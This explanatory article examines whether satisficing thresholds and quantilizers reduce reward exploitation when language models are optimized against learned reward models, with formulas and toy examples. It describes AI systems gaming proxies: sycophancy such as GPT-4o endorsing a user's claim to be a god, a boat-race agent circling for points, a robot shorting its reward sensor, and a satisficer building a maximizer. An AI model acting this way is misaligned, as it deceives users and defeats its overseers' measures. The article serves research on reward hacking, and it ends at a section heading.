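# Whether satisficing objectives over learned reward models curb or spread reward exploitation

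## Reward models, over-optimization and the idea of "good enough"

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the quality of another model's output, usually a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from these choices and then replaces the people who made them, scoring far more answers than they could read. Its score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the actual quality of the answer, which nobody observes directly.

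The proxy reward can differ from the true reward. A language model under strong pressure to score well may start to produce exploits, which are outputs with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. One suggested remedy is a satisficing objective, which sets a threshold on the proxy reward and treats every output at or above it as good enough, without ranking those outputs. The idea comes from the study of human decisions, where it described people selling houses and choosing chess moves. Turning it into an objective for a language model requires an extra choice that the house seller did not have to make.

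### Learning a score and optimizing it

Training starts from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers, *a* and *b*, and marks the better one. The usual statistical model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and puts the probability that the annotator prefers *a* at

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change them. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and anyone who wants a particular score to mean "good enough" has to fix the scale first.

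Developers then optimize against the score in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop, a reference model supplies a penalty alongside the score. The reference model is normally the language model as it stood before this training, and the probabilities it gives to outputs are the base distribution, written π₀ here. The penalty is a charge for moving away from π₀. Take the outputs that the trained distribution π produces, work out by what factor each has become more probable than it was under π₀, and average the logarithm of that factor: the result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

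(average proxy reward under π) − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point. The best π multiplies the base probability of each output *y* by exp(λ r(y)) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two outputs' scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes more likely relative to the other by a factor of exp(0.1λ), whether both scores are low or high. The penalty therefore limits the shift toward high-scoring outputs, but there is no score above which π stops favoring higher ones.

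The other method, best-of-*n*, changes no parameters. It draws *n* outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the base is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 nats (natural-logarithm units) for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. The divergence therefore grows slowly as *n* increases.

### Over-optimization

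Over-optimization is the stage at which more optimization raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized model does get better at scoring well, but the score doesn't quite measure the intended goal. Lambert's examples of the results include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, rare tokens that a model repeats because an accident of the reward model's training gave them a high value, and sycophancy. In April 2025, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data that overweights supportiveness can reinforce answers of that kind.

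Selection alone is enough to cause over-optimization. In an auction, the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf and colleagues point out that best-of-*n* has the same problem. The more candidates it draws, the more likely it is that the top-scoring output is one the reward model has badly overrated.

The standard measurement of the effect dates from 2022. Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human annotators with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the researchers optimized GPT-3-series language models against the proxies while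 they watched the gold score. It rose, peaked and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the base, the gold score under best-of-*n* followed

d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning d(α − β log d), where α and β depend on things such as the size of the proxy model. The first curve is a parabola. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the language model is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose this form from runs with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run that went to 60,000.

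Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. Whatever the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the trained model had moved from the base model, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. Lambert, by contrast, expects a stronger penalty to reduce over-optimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their finding might depend heavily on training settings, and they switched the penalty off for their other runs.

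The weak point of the design is the gold model. Because it is itself learned, the experiment leaves out the ways human labels fail to capture what people want. Lambert, however, describes a 2022 experiment that used human preference data. Bai and colleagues split the data in half and trained a reward model on each half. A language model optimized against the first reward model also scored higher on the second until about 150,000 training samples, after which the gains stopped carrying over.

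More recent work finds the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of ordinary best-of-*n* still rises and then falls as *n* grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much more data would help. In its mathematical model, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on *M*. More data therefore helps only slowly in this model, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40%.

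An imperfect reward model does not always make the true reward rise and then fall, however. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the true reward under best-of-*n* rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as *n* grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere. This proxy ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-*n* picks the same output as it would with the true reward. A fixed threshold, however, can accept worse outputs than intended. If every score is 0.3 too high, outputs with a true reward of 0.4 pass a threshold of 0.7.

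### A three-class example

A toy case makes the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose that a language model can produce only three kinds of output for some prompt.

| Class | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs | 0.900 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good outputs | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploits | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 |

The reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs correctly. Without optimization, the language model earns an average true reward of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.099 × 0.8 ≈ 0.439. A perfect maximizer of the proxy reward returns only exploits and earns a true reward of 0.

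Best-of-*n* lies between the two. It returns an exploit whenever at least one of its *n* draws is an exploit, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise, it returns a good output if it drew one and an ordinary output if it didn't. Its average true reward is 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ.

| *n* | Chance of returning an exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
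| 1 | 0.1% | 0.440 | 0.439 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.729 | 0.713 |
| 38 | 3.7% | 0.800 | 0.763 |
| 600 | 45% | 0.890 | 0.439 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.926 | 0.294 |

The true reward peaks at *n* = 38. By *n* = 600 the entire gain is lost, and beyond that the user would do better with a single unselected answer. The proxy column shows no sign of this decline.

### Search until something is good enough

Herbert Simon wanted a realistic account of how people choose. The economic theory of the time assumed a decision-maker who knows all the alternatives, can work out the consequences of each, and picks the best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) replaced the fine-grained scale of value with two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Psychologists call that threshold the aspiration level. A companion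 paper in 1956 examined the decision-maker's environment and introduced the word "satisfice". In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) summarized the procedure as forming an aspiration, examining alternatives, and choosing the first one that meets it.

Simon defended satisficing against the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. He replied that a seller may never see the two offers side by side, because the seller has to accept or refuse each one before the next arrives. He also argued that satisficing takes less thinking. In two chess positions he worked through, the next sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a player looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one had to examine fewer than 100.

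Simon's house seller stops early to save effort. This gives up some value, because the seller reads prices correctly and $25,000 really is more money than a lower offer. With a reward model, the reason to stop early is that the highest scores may be the least trustworthy, so stopping might gain value even if searching further took no effort. Simon's work supplies the form of the rule, but no evidence that the rule protects against a faulty measure.

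### What the threshold leaves open

In his 1955 paper, Simon conceded that his procedure guarantees neither that a satisfactory option exists nor that there is only one. To choose among several, he added the rule of taking the first satisfactory option examined. This rule determines the house seller's choice, because the market fixes the order of the offers. It is much less useful for predicting the choice of a chess player who has two forced mates available, since, as Simon admitted, no theory predicts which one the player will look at first. Simon also let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, which leaves fewer of them.

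A training objective has no built-in order of search. The accepted set is the set of outputs whose proxy reward reaches the threshold τ. The simplest satisficing objective is the probability that the language model's output is in the accepted set, which is at most 1. In the three-class example with τ = 0.7, the accepted set contains the good outputs and the exploits. A language model that writes only good outputs achieves the maximum of 1, but so does one that writes only exploits or any mixture of the two, because the objective does not depend on how probability is divided among accepted outputs. Even the perfect maximizer, whose true reward is 0, achieves this maximum.

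"Spread it evenly" sounds like an answer, but it can mean two different things.

The base-weighted rule samples from the accepted set in proportion to the base distribution. If the accepted set has total base probability *p*, each output *y* in it gets probability π₀(y)/p, and everything outside gets zero. This is what Simon's procedure turns into when the search consists of sampling. Draw outputs from the base model one at a time and return the first that reaches τ. An accepted output *y* can come up on the first draw, or on the second after one rejection, and so on, which gives

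π₀(y) + (1 − p)π₀(y) + (1 − p)²π₀(y) + … = π₀(y)/p.

In the three-class example *p* is 0.1, so the search takes ten draws on average.

The equal-count rule gives each of the *N* distinct outputs in the accepted set a probability of 1/*N*, however likely the base model was to write it. Suppose only two outputs clear the threshold, with base probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. The base-weighted rule returns them 90% and 10% of the time, while the equal-count rule returns each 50% of the time.

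Among all distributions confined to the accepted set, the equal-count rule has the highest entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, and the base-weighted rule has the smallest KL divergence from the base, π₀. For any π confined to the accepted set, the divergence from π₀ equals log(1/*p*) plus the divergence from the base-weighted rule. The second term is zero only when π is the base-weighted rule, so the minimum divergence is log(1/*p*). In the three-class example, this is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

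The difference also shows up in training. If a developer replaces the proxy reward with a flat reward of 1 for reaching τ and keeps the KL penalty, the exact solution multiplies the weight of every accepted output by the same factor, exp(λ). Accepted outputs therefore keep the proportions they had in the base distribution, and scoring further above the threshold brings no extra reward. As λ grows, this solution approaches the base-weighted rule. If the developer replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, the solution gives all accepted outputs equal probability, and it approaches the equal-count rule as the bonus shrinks relative to the reward. Two training set-ups with the same reward model and threshold can therefore have very different target distributions. The three-class example includes enough information to apply the base-weighted rule, but the equal-count rule also requires the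 numbers of distinct good outputs and distinct exploits, which base probabilities do not supply.

The dispute is over whether a threshold lowers or raises the exploit share, the fraction of probability that goes to exploits. On one view it curbs exploitation, because an objective that gives no extra reward above the threshold removes the incentive to search for extreme scores. This view also cites a proven bound on how much more likely an exploit can become under quantilizers, which are base-weighted rules that sample from a fixed top fraction of the base distribution. On the opposite view it spreads exploitation, because an exploit that clears the threshold counts as fully acceptable, and a rule that disregards the base distribution gives the strangest exploit the same probability as a good answer. A third view, based on the goal rather than the sampling rule, is that a target is something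 to meet, so a system that overshoots it has already gone wrong.

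## The case that a threshold curbs exploitation

In the three-class example, a perfect maximizer of the proxy reward returns only exploits, while the base-weighted rule with a threshold of 0.7 returns an exploit about once in a hundred outputs. Defenders of thresholds argue that this is not just a product of convenient numbers, because they can prove a limit on how much more common the rule makes any output, without knowing where the reward model is wrong.

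### The quantilizer and its bound

The limit applies to the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Taylor was writing about AI agents in general, not language models. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it, the worry was an agent whose goal omits something its operators care about, such as a stock-trading system that makes money regardless of whether it crashes the market. MIRI presents quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing.

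A quantilizer ranks all outputs by proxy reward and keeps outputs from the top down until their total probability under the base model reaches a chosen fraction *q*. It then samples from these in proportion to their base-model probabilities. The lowest proxy reward among the kept outputs acts as the threshold. When *q* = 1, the quantilizer is the base model, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to outputs the base model might write.

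Write Q(y) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to output *y*. Outputs above the cutoff get π₀(y)/q, and outputs below it get zero. The only awkward case is an output *b* that straddles the cutoff, because including all of it would take the total past *q*. It gets whatever probability remains, which is 1 − A/q, where A is the base probability of everything ranked above it. Since *b* brings the total to at least *q*, A + π₀(b) ≥ q, and rearranging gives 1 − A/q ≤ π₀(b)/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the boundary case this way. So for every output,

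Q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q.

Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

(average cost under Q) ≤ (1/q) × (average cost under π₀).

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the base model, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. This bound holds for any measure of harm, even one that nobody has written down.

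If an exploit has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the share of outputs that are exploits. When exploits have base probability *ε*, that share is at most *ε*/*q*. In the three-class example with *q* = 0.1, that is 0.001/0.1, or 1%. The other 99% of outputs are good, so the average true reward is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The highest average for best-of-*n* in the same example was 0.763, at *n* = 38.

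| *q* | Exploit share | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.440 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.480 | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.802 | 0.792 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.804 | 0.784 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.820 | 0.720 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |

The exploit share equals ε/q in every row, so the example is a worst case. This is because its exploits have the highest scores and the quantilizer always keeps the top of the list. If some exploits scored below the cutoff, the share would be smaller.

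The proxy column rises all the way down the table, even as the true reward collapses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, likewise describes this setting as a risky knob, because turning it appears to improve performance until something fails. Too little pressure also limits performance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models with a softer form of best-of-*n*, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates. The better settings raised the rate of safe task completion eight or nine points above the unsteered model's 43.8%, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

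The bound also covers a threshold fixed in advance. If the accepted set has base probability *p*, the base-weighted rule multiplies each accepted output's probability by 1/p, so *p* replaces *q* in the bound. The protection therefore depends on how often the base model clears the threshold. It clears 0.7 one time in ten but 0.9 only one time in a thousand, always with an exploit, and a guarantee that exploits become at most a thousand times more common is worthless. On a hard prompt, even a modest threshold can make the guarantee worthless. A quantilizer avoids this by lowering the threshold until a fraction *q* of the base distribution qualifies.

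### Why no other rule does better without knowing the errors

The base model also trivially satisfies the cost bound but improves nothing. Taylor's stronger result is that the quantilizer achieves the highest average proxy reward of all rules that keep the average of every non-negative cost within 1/q times its average under the base model.

If a rule P meets the requirement for every cost function, it must meet it for a cost of 1 on a single output *y* and 0 on all others. The average of that cost is P(y) under the rule and π₀(y) under the base distribution, so P(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q. The requirement thus caps each output's probability. The quantilizer is the rule with the highest average score under these caps. It gives the top-scoring output all the probability its cap allows, then does the same for the next output, and continues until the probability runs out.

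Best-of-10, like the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, makes no output more than ten times as likely. In the three-class example it returns exploits just under 1% of the time, about as often as the quantilizer. But 35% of the time all ten of its draws are ordinary outputs, and it has to return one of them. Its average true reward is 0.65, compared with 0.79 for the quantilizer.

Carey considers an adversary who responds to whatever rule a developer picks by putting all the hidden cost on the output whose probability the rule increases by the largest factor relative to the base model. A rule that sometimes returns an output the base model would never write has no guarantee, because good average behavior under the base distribution gives no information about that output.

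"Optimal" therefore means optimal for someone who knows only how harmful the reward model's mistakes are on average under the base distribution. Someone who knows more can do better. For example, a developer who had noticed that every output scoring exactly 1.0 was an exploit would remove those outputs and keep the rest, for a true reward of 0.8. Other methods of restraining optimization try to use such information. The cap also limits excellent outputs as much as exploits. When *q* = 0.1, an excellent answer that the base model writes once in a million tries can appear at most once in a hundred thousand.

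*Embedded Agency* states the bound in terms of error. Suppose the proxy's average error under a trusted distribution is below *c*. In the worst case, all of that error consists of overestimates among the top fraction *f* of outputs, so when an agent samples from this fraction, the proxy overestimates by at most *c/f* on average. A developer who will tolerate an average overestimate of *r* can then set *f* = *c/r*. In the three-class example, the average error is 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives *f* = 0.1. The bound does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, so rare, enormous overestimates do not weaken it as long as the average error stays small.

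### The bound covers averages, one decision at a time

An average is a sensible measure when a bad answer is merely useless or flattering, but it is harder to accept when one output can do irreversible harm. Suppose a base model writes a dangerous output once in ten million answers, and a service built on it returns a hundred million answers a day. Quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 could raise the number of dangerous outputs from ten a day to a hundred, which is within the proven bound. Whether an operator should accept that increase depends on what the outputs do, and if the harm was already intolerable, limiting its increase to a factor of ten is not reassuring.

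Repetition causes a different problem. MIRI notes that, by Taylor's own analysis, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes two decisions and quantilizes each separately with *q* = 1/8, it can make a particular pair of decisions 64 times as likely as it was before quantilizing. Quantilizing the pair as a single choice, again with *q* = 1/8, keeps the factor at 8. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision, quantilizing separately still raises the average harm at most eightfold. That limit can fail when the harm comes from the combination, as when two edits to a program are harmless individually but open a security hole together.

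For a language model, this is a reason to apply the rule to whole answers rather than to each token. A rule that kept the top half of the base distribution at each token could, over 500 tokens, multiply the probability of some answer by as much as 2⁵⁰⁰, which is too large a bound to be useful. For an agent working through a long task, the rule would have to apply to the whole run, so the developer would need to sample and score many complete runs to find the top tenth.

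MIRI reports another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose the base model's outputs do an average of 5 units of harm and 5 units of good, and the proxy misses both. The two cancel, so the base model looks safe. Under the bound, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could do up to 50 units of harm, with no guarantee that it does any of the good. Safety therefore requires the base model's average harm to be small before subtracting any benefits.

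### Choosing evenly when some rewards are corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a guarantee for an agent that uses an explicit threshold. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and is corrupt if the two differ. One of their examples of corruption is a boat-racing game in which a trained agent got a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race. In another, an imaginary house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

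They measured performance by regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows which environment it is in. They first showed that if corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. This is because every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − r but the corruption produces the same observations. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

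Everitt and colleagues showed that two obvious kinds of agent can suffer close to the maximum possible regret even when the number of corrupt states is limited. The first maximizes observed reward, so it goes to the corrupt state whenever that state has the highest reading. The second, more careful agent treats observed reward as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects. It sees each state's reward only while in that state, so it can never check a suspicious reading from elsewhere. It ends up preferring one particular reading, which the corrupt state may produce.

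The threshold agent does much better under the same assumptions. These are as follows, writing *S* for the number of states and *m* for the limit on corrupt ones (the paper's own symbol for this limit is *q*, which has nothing to do with the quantilizer's *q*):

- At most *m* states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.
- The agent can stay in any state it likes.
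- High rewards are common. For every τ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction τ of the states have a reward below τ. At least half the states must therefore offer 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must offer 0.9 or more.

(The paper also allows for a set of states that the designers know to be uncorrupted. The derivation below assumes there are none.)

The agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random, with equal probabilities, from those whose observed reward is at least τ, goes there and stays. By the last assumption, at least (1 − τ)S states clear the threshold. In the worst case, all *m* corrupt states clear it too and have a true reward of 0, so the chance of picking one is at most m/((1 − τ)S). Any other pick earns at least τ. The average true reward is therefore at least

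τ × (1 − m/((1 − τ)S)).

A higher threshold raises the first factor, because each honest state in the accepted set is worth more. It lowers the second, because fewer honest states remain to dilute the corrupt ones. The derivative with respect to τ is 1 − (m/S)/(1 − τ)², which is zero at

τ = 1 − √(m/S).

With this threshold, the guaranteed true reward is (1 − √(m/S))², and the regret per step is at most one minus that.

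If one of 100 states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √0.01 = 0.9. At least ten states clear it, so the agent picks an honest one with probability at least 0.9 and earns at least 0.9 from it, guaranteeing an expected true reward of at least 0.81. A threshold of 0.5 guarantees only 0.49 because the agent settles for mediocre states. A threshold of 0.98 also guarantees only 0.49, because it may leave just two accepted states, one of them corrupt. If only 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold reduces the regret to about 0.06.

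Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were themselves scattered at random. They compare it to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on typical lists and slow on a few. The shuffle protects against someone deliberately supplying a slow list. Random choice helps in the boat race and the shower because the corrupt states are exactly the ones a maximizer would choose, just as an adversary would choose the slow lists.

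This agent applies the earlier equal-count rule to states. Its guarantee depends on how many honest and corrupt states clear the threshold, not on the base distribution. Extending the result to a language model would require showing that, among the answers the reward model accepts, distinct good answers greatly outnumber distinct exploits.

Everitt and colleagues ran into a version of this difficulty. In most environments an agent can't earn much by standing still, so they considered picking at random among high-reward policies (a policy is a complete plan of behavior) instead of states. This fails if many policies visit the same corrupt state, because the agent is then picking among different routes to one mistake. Their solution is to require that the policies in the draw earn their rewards from separate sets of states, and to weight each policy by the size of its set. The bound keeps the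 form τ(1 − m/N), where *N* is now the total number of states in those sets. They describe the resulting agent as unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy. Paraphrases create the same kind of overlap in a language model, since a thousand rewordings of one flattering answer count as separate outputs but all exploit the same mistake.

### What happened in the gridworld

The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. Everitt and colleagues compared the threshold agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each move and usually picks the one it values most, and with a softmax version, which picks moves at random but favors those with higher values. Each agent had 100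 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward. The last column, calculated rather than measured, is what an agent would earn by choosing evenly between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
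| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning had an average observed reward of about 0.92 in all three settings but a true reward near zero. With two or four goal tiles, the threshold agents had similar observed rewards but much higher true rewards, from 0.5 to 0.77. The theorem's guarantee, which would be 0.64 for one corrupt state in 25, doesn't apply here. It assumes that high rewards are common, and at most four of the grid's 25 tiles offer more than 0.1.

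The row for one goal tile is less encouraging. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so under each one the agent should accept the same two tiles and choose evenly between them. With a threshold of 0.8, however, the agent earned 0.049, so it spent little more than 5% of its time on the goal tile. Bad luck can't explain this over a hundred runs. Whatever the cause, the agent in the grid did not choose as evenly as the agent in the proof.

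Results also vary widely between runs, which the averages do not show. Because the agent stays on the tile it picks, a single run tends to earn either about 0.9 or nothing, and the standard deviations for four goal tiles lie between 0.32 and 0.39. An operator who gets only one run has roughly a one-in-five chance of an agent that stays on the corrupt tile permanently. A language model samples again for each answer, so its users would see a mix of both outcomes instead.

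Softmax did badly because it randomizes over actions rather than states. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states and many actions, where one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1 and all the others lead to a corrupt state. An agent that spreads its choices over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that chooses evenly between the two states ends up there half the time.

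The paper offers an estimate for the boat race rather than an experiment. The circling strategy scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent with a threshold low enough to accept the winning score could choose from many policies that win races. A threshold works best in cases like this, where accepting a slightly lower proxy score makes room for many policies that do the intended task.

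### When quantilizing beats imitation and maximizing

Carey asked when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than its two extremes, the base model and the maximizer. Carey split the true reward into the proxy reward plus an "implicit reward" for everything the proxy leaves out. An exploit in the three-class example has an implicit reward of −1. Human demonstrations provide the base distribution, and Carey assumed that their average implicit reward is at least −k. A teacher may then forget to mention something in the instructions, but must get it mostly right in the demonstrations.

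If the proxy never underrates an output, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus *k*/*q*. In the three-class example, *k* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.802 − 0.01 = 0.792, the figure found above.

If the proxy can underrate outputs by up to *c*, the possible loss grows by c(1 − q)/q, which is large relative to *c* when *q* is small. Suppose a reward model overrates a tenth of all outputs by 1 and underrates the rest by 0.1. Its average error is only 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, because the underestimates nearly cancel the overestimates. But if the overrated outputs have the highest scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 returns only those outputs, and its average error is 1. Developers can avoid this problem by counting underestimates as zero when they compute the average. The average is then 0.1, and dividing it by *q* gives 1, which matches the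 quantilizer's average error.

Carey's theorems sort the possibilities by what limits exist on the proxy's errors.

| Limits on the proxy's errors | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Underrates by at most *c*; may overrate by any amount | Quantilizer |
| Overrates by at most *c*; may underrate by any amount | Maximizer or base model, depending on the numbers |
| May overrate or underrate by any amount | Base model |

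The middle row makes sense when *c* is small. If the proxy never overestimates by much, the top-scoring output is nearly as good as its score suggests, and giving up any of the score is wasteful. But if both rewards run from 0 to 1 and exploits give some worthless outputs perfect scores, *c* is 1 and the maximizer's guarantee is 1 − 1 = 0. A quantilizer can still give a useful guarantee in that case, provided that someone has measured the overestimates separately.

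Moving away from the base model must also be worthwhile. A smaller *q* raises both the proxy reward and the possible loss k/q, and this trade is worthwhile only if clearly better outputs are fairly common. If good outputs in the three-class example had a base probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.099, with ordinary outputs making up the difference, exploits would be 0.001/0.0011, or 91%, of the outputs that clear a threshold of 0.7. The true reward would be 0.07, compared with 0.40 for the base model. No choice of *q* would help, because exploits would outnumber good outputs at any cutoff.

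Carey tested the idea in three simulated games, each with a proxy that a maximizer could abuse. In Mountain Car, the proxy was how far right a car had moved, and the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In Hopper, it was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and the maximizer fell over. In Video Pinball, it was the game's own score, and the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalized. The base distributions were 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded games played by people. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the top-scoring fraction *q* of these games.

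All the maximizers gamed their proxies, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but those with larger values of *q* did not, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract reports that quantilizing outperformed the baselines, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

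The pattern doesn't match the theory either. Video Pinball was the only game in which the guarantee held, because the implicit reward there could never be positive. Carey notes that the theorem covers an exact quantilizer, while those in the experiment learned an approximation from a sample of the base distribution. The samples were small, with the top 1% amounting to about four of the 380 games in Video Pinball and 38 in Hopper. A language model's developers can draw as many outputs as their budget allows, which solves the shortage of data, but training would still produce only an approximation.

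### Where a trusted base distribution would come from

Every guarantee for the base-weighted rule has the form "at most 1/q times as bad as the base distribution", so the base distribution itself has to be trustworthy. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. An AI system trying to reduce cancer rates would then be unlikely to do it by giving people some other fatal illness, because hardly any human would try that.

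Language models make this suggestion far more practical than it was in 2016. A model trained on human writing roughly imitates how people write, and anyone who runs it can sample from it. There is also some reason to trust the reward model on these samples, because they tend to resemble its training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* attributes the failures of best-of-*n* to reward models that are accurate only on typical samples from the base model. The quantilizer's guarantee requires no more accuracy than that, provided typical samples make up all but a small enough fraction of the base model's output.

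How rare exploits must be in the base distribution depends on *q*. If they made up 5% of it instead of 0.1%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could return them half the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, people would have to examine about 3,000 base outputs and find no exploits. The reward model can't do this for them, because exploits are the outputs it gets wrong. Sampling from the accepted set requires fewer checks. If people found no exploits in about 300 accepted outputs, they could be 95% confident that the exploit share there is below 1%.

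A trustworthy base distribution may also have too little variety. A very accurate model of one careful expert might give nearly all its probability to a single answer. Its top tenth would then be mostly that answer, so quantilizing would change almost nothing. The method requires a base model whose answers vary in quality but are seldom terrible.

Another objection is that a satisficing agent that can take actions might build a maximizer to do the job, since that is a reliable way to clear a threshold. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. But writing code and configuring other AI systems are now routine tasks for language models, so that condition may not hold for a current base model. *Embedded Agency* also doubts that, in the long run, quantilizing would carry over to new agents a quantilizer might build.

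The base distribution also doesn't stay fixed in practice. Developers often train a model in several rounds, and each round can take the previous round's result as its reference. When it does, the factors multiply. In the three-class example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 raises exploits from 0.1% of outputs to 1%. A second round that uses this result as its base distribution raises them to 10%, and a third raises them to 100%, even though no single round makes any output more than ten times as likely.

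## The case that a threshold spreads exploitation

A quantilizer's protection comes from its base distribution, and the threshold does not exclude exploits that score above it. A critic can therefore argue that a satisficing objective replaces the one exploit a maximizer would choose with many others that meet the threshold.

This argument draws on several sources. The parts about indifference and "retargetable" decision rules come from work on AI agents in general, and the evidence on hard prompts comes from studies of programming and mathematics. The arguments about counting and variety follow from the definitions of the rules and rest more on arithmetic than on experiments.

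### Indifference above the threshold

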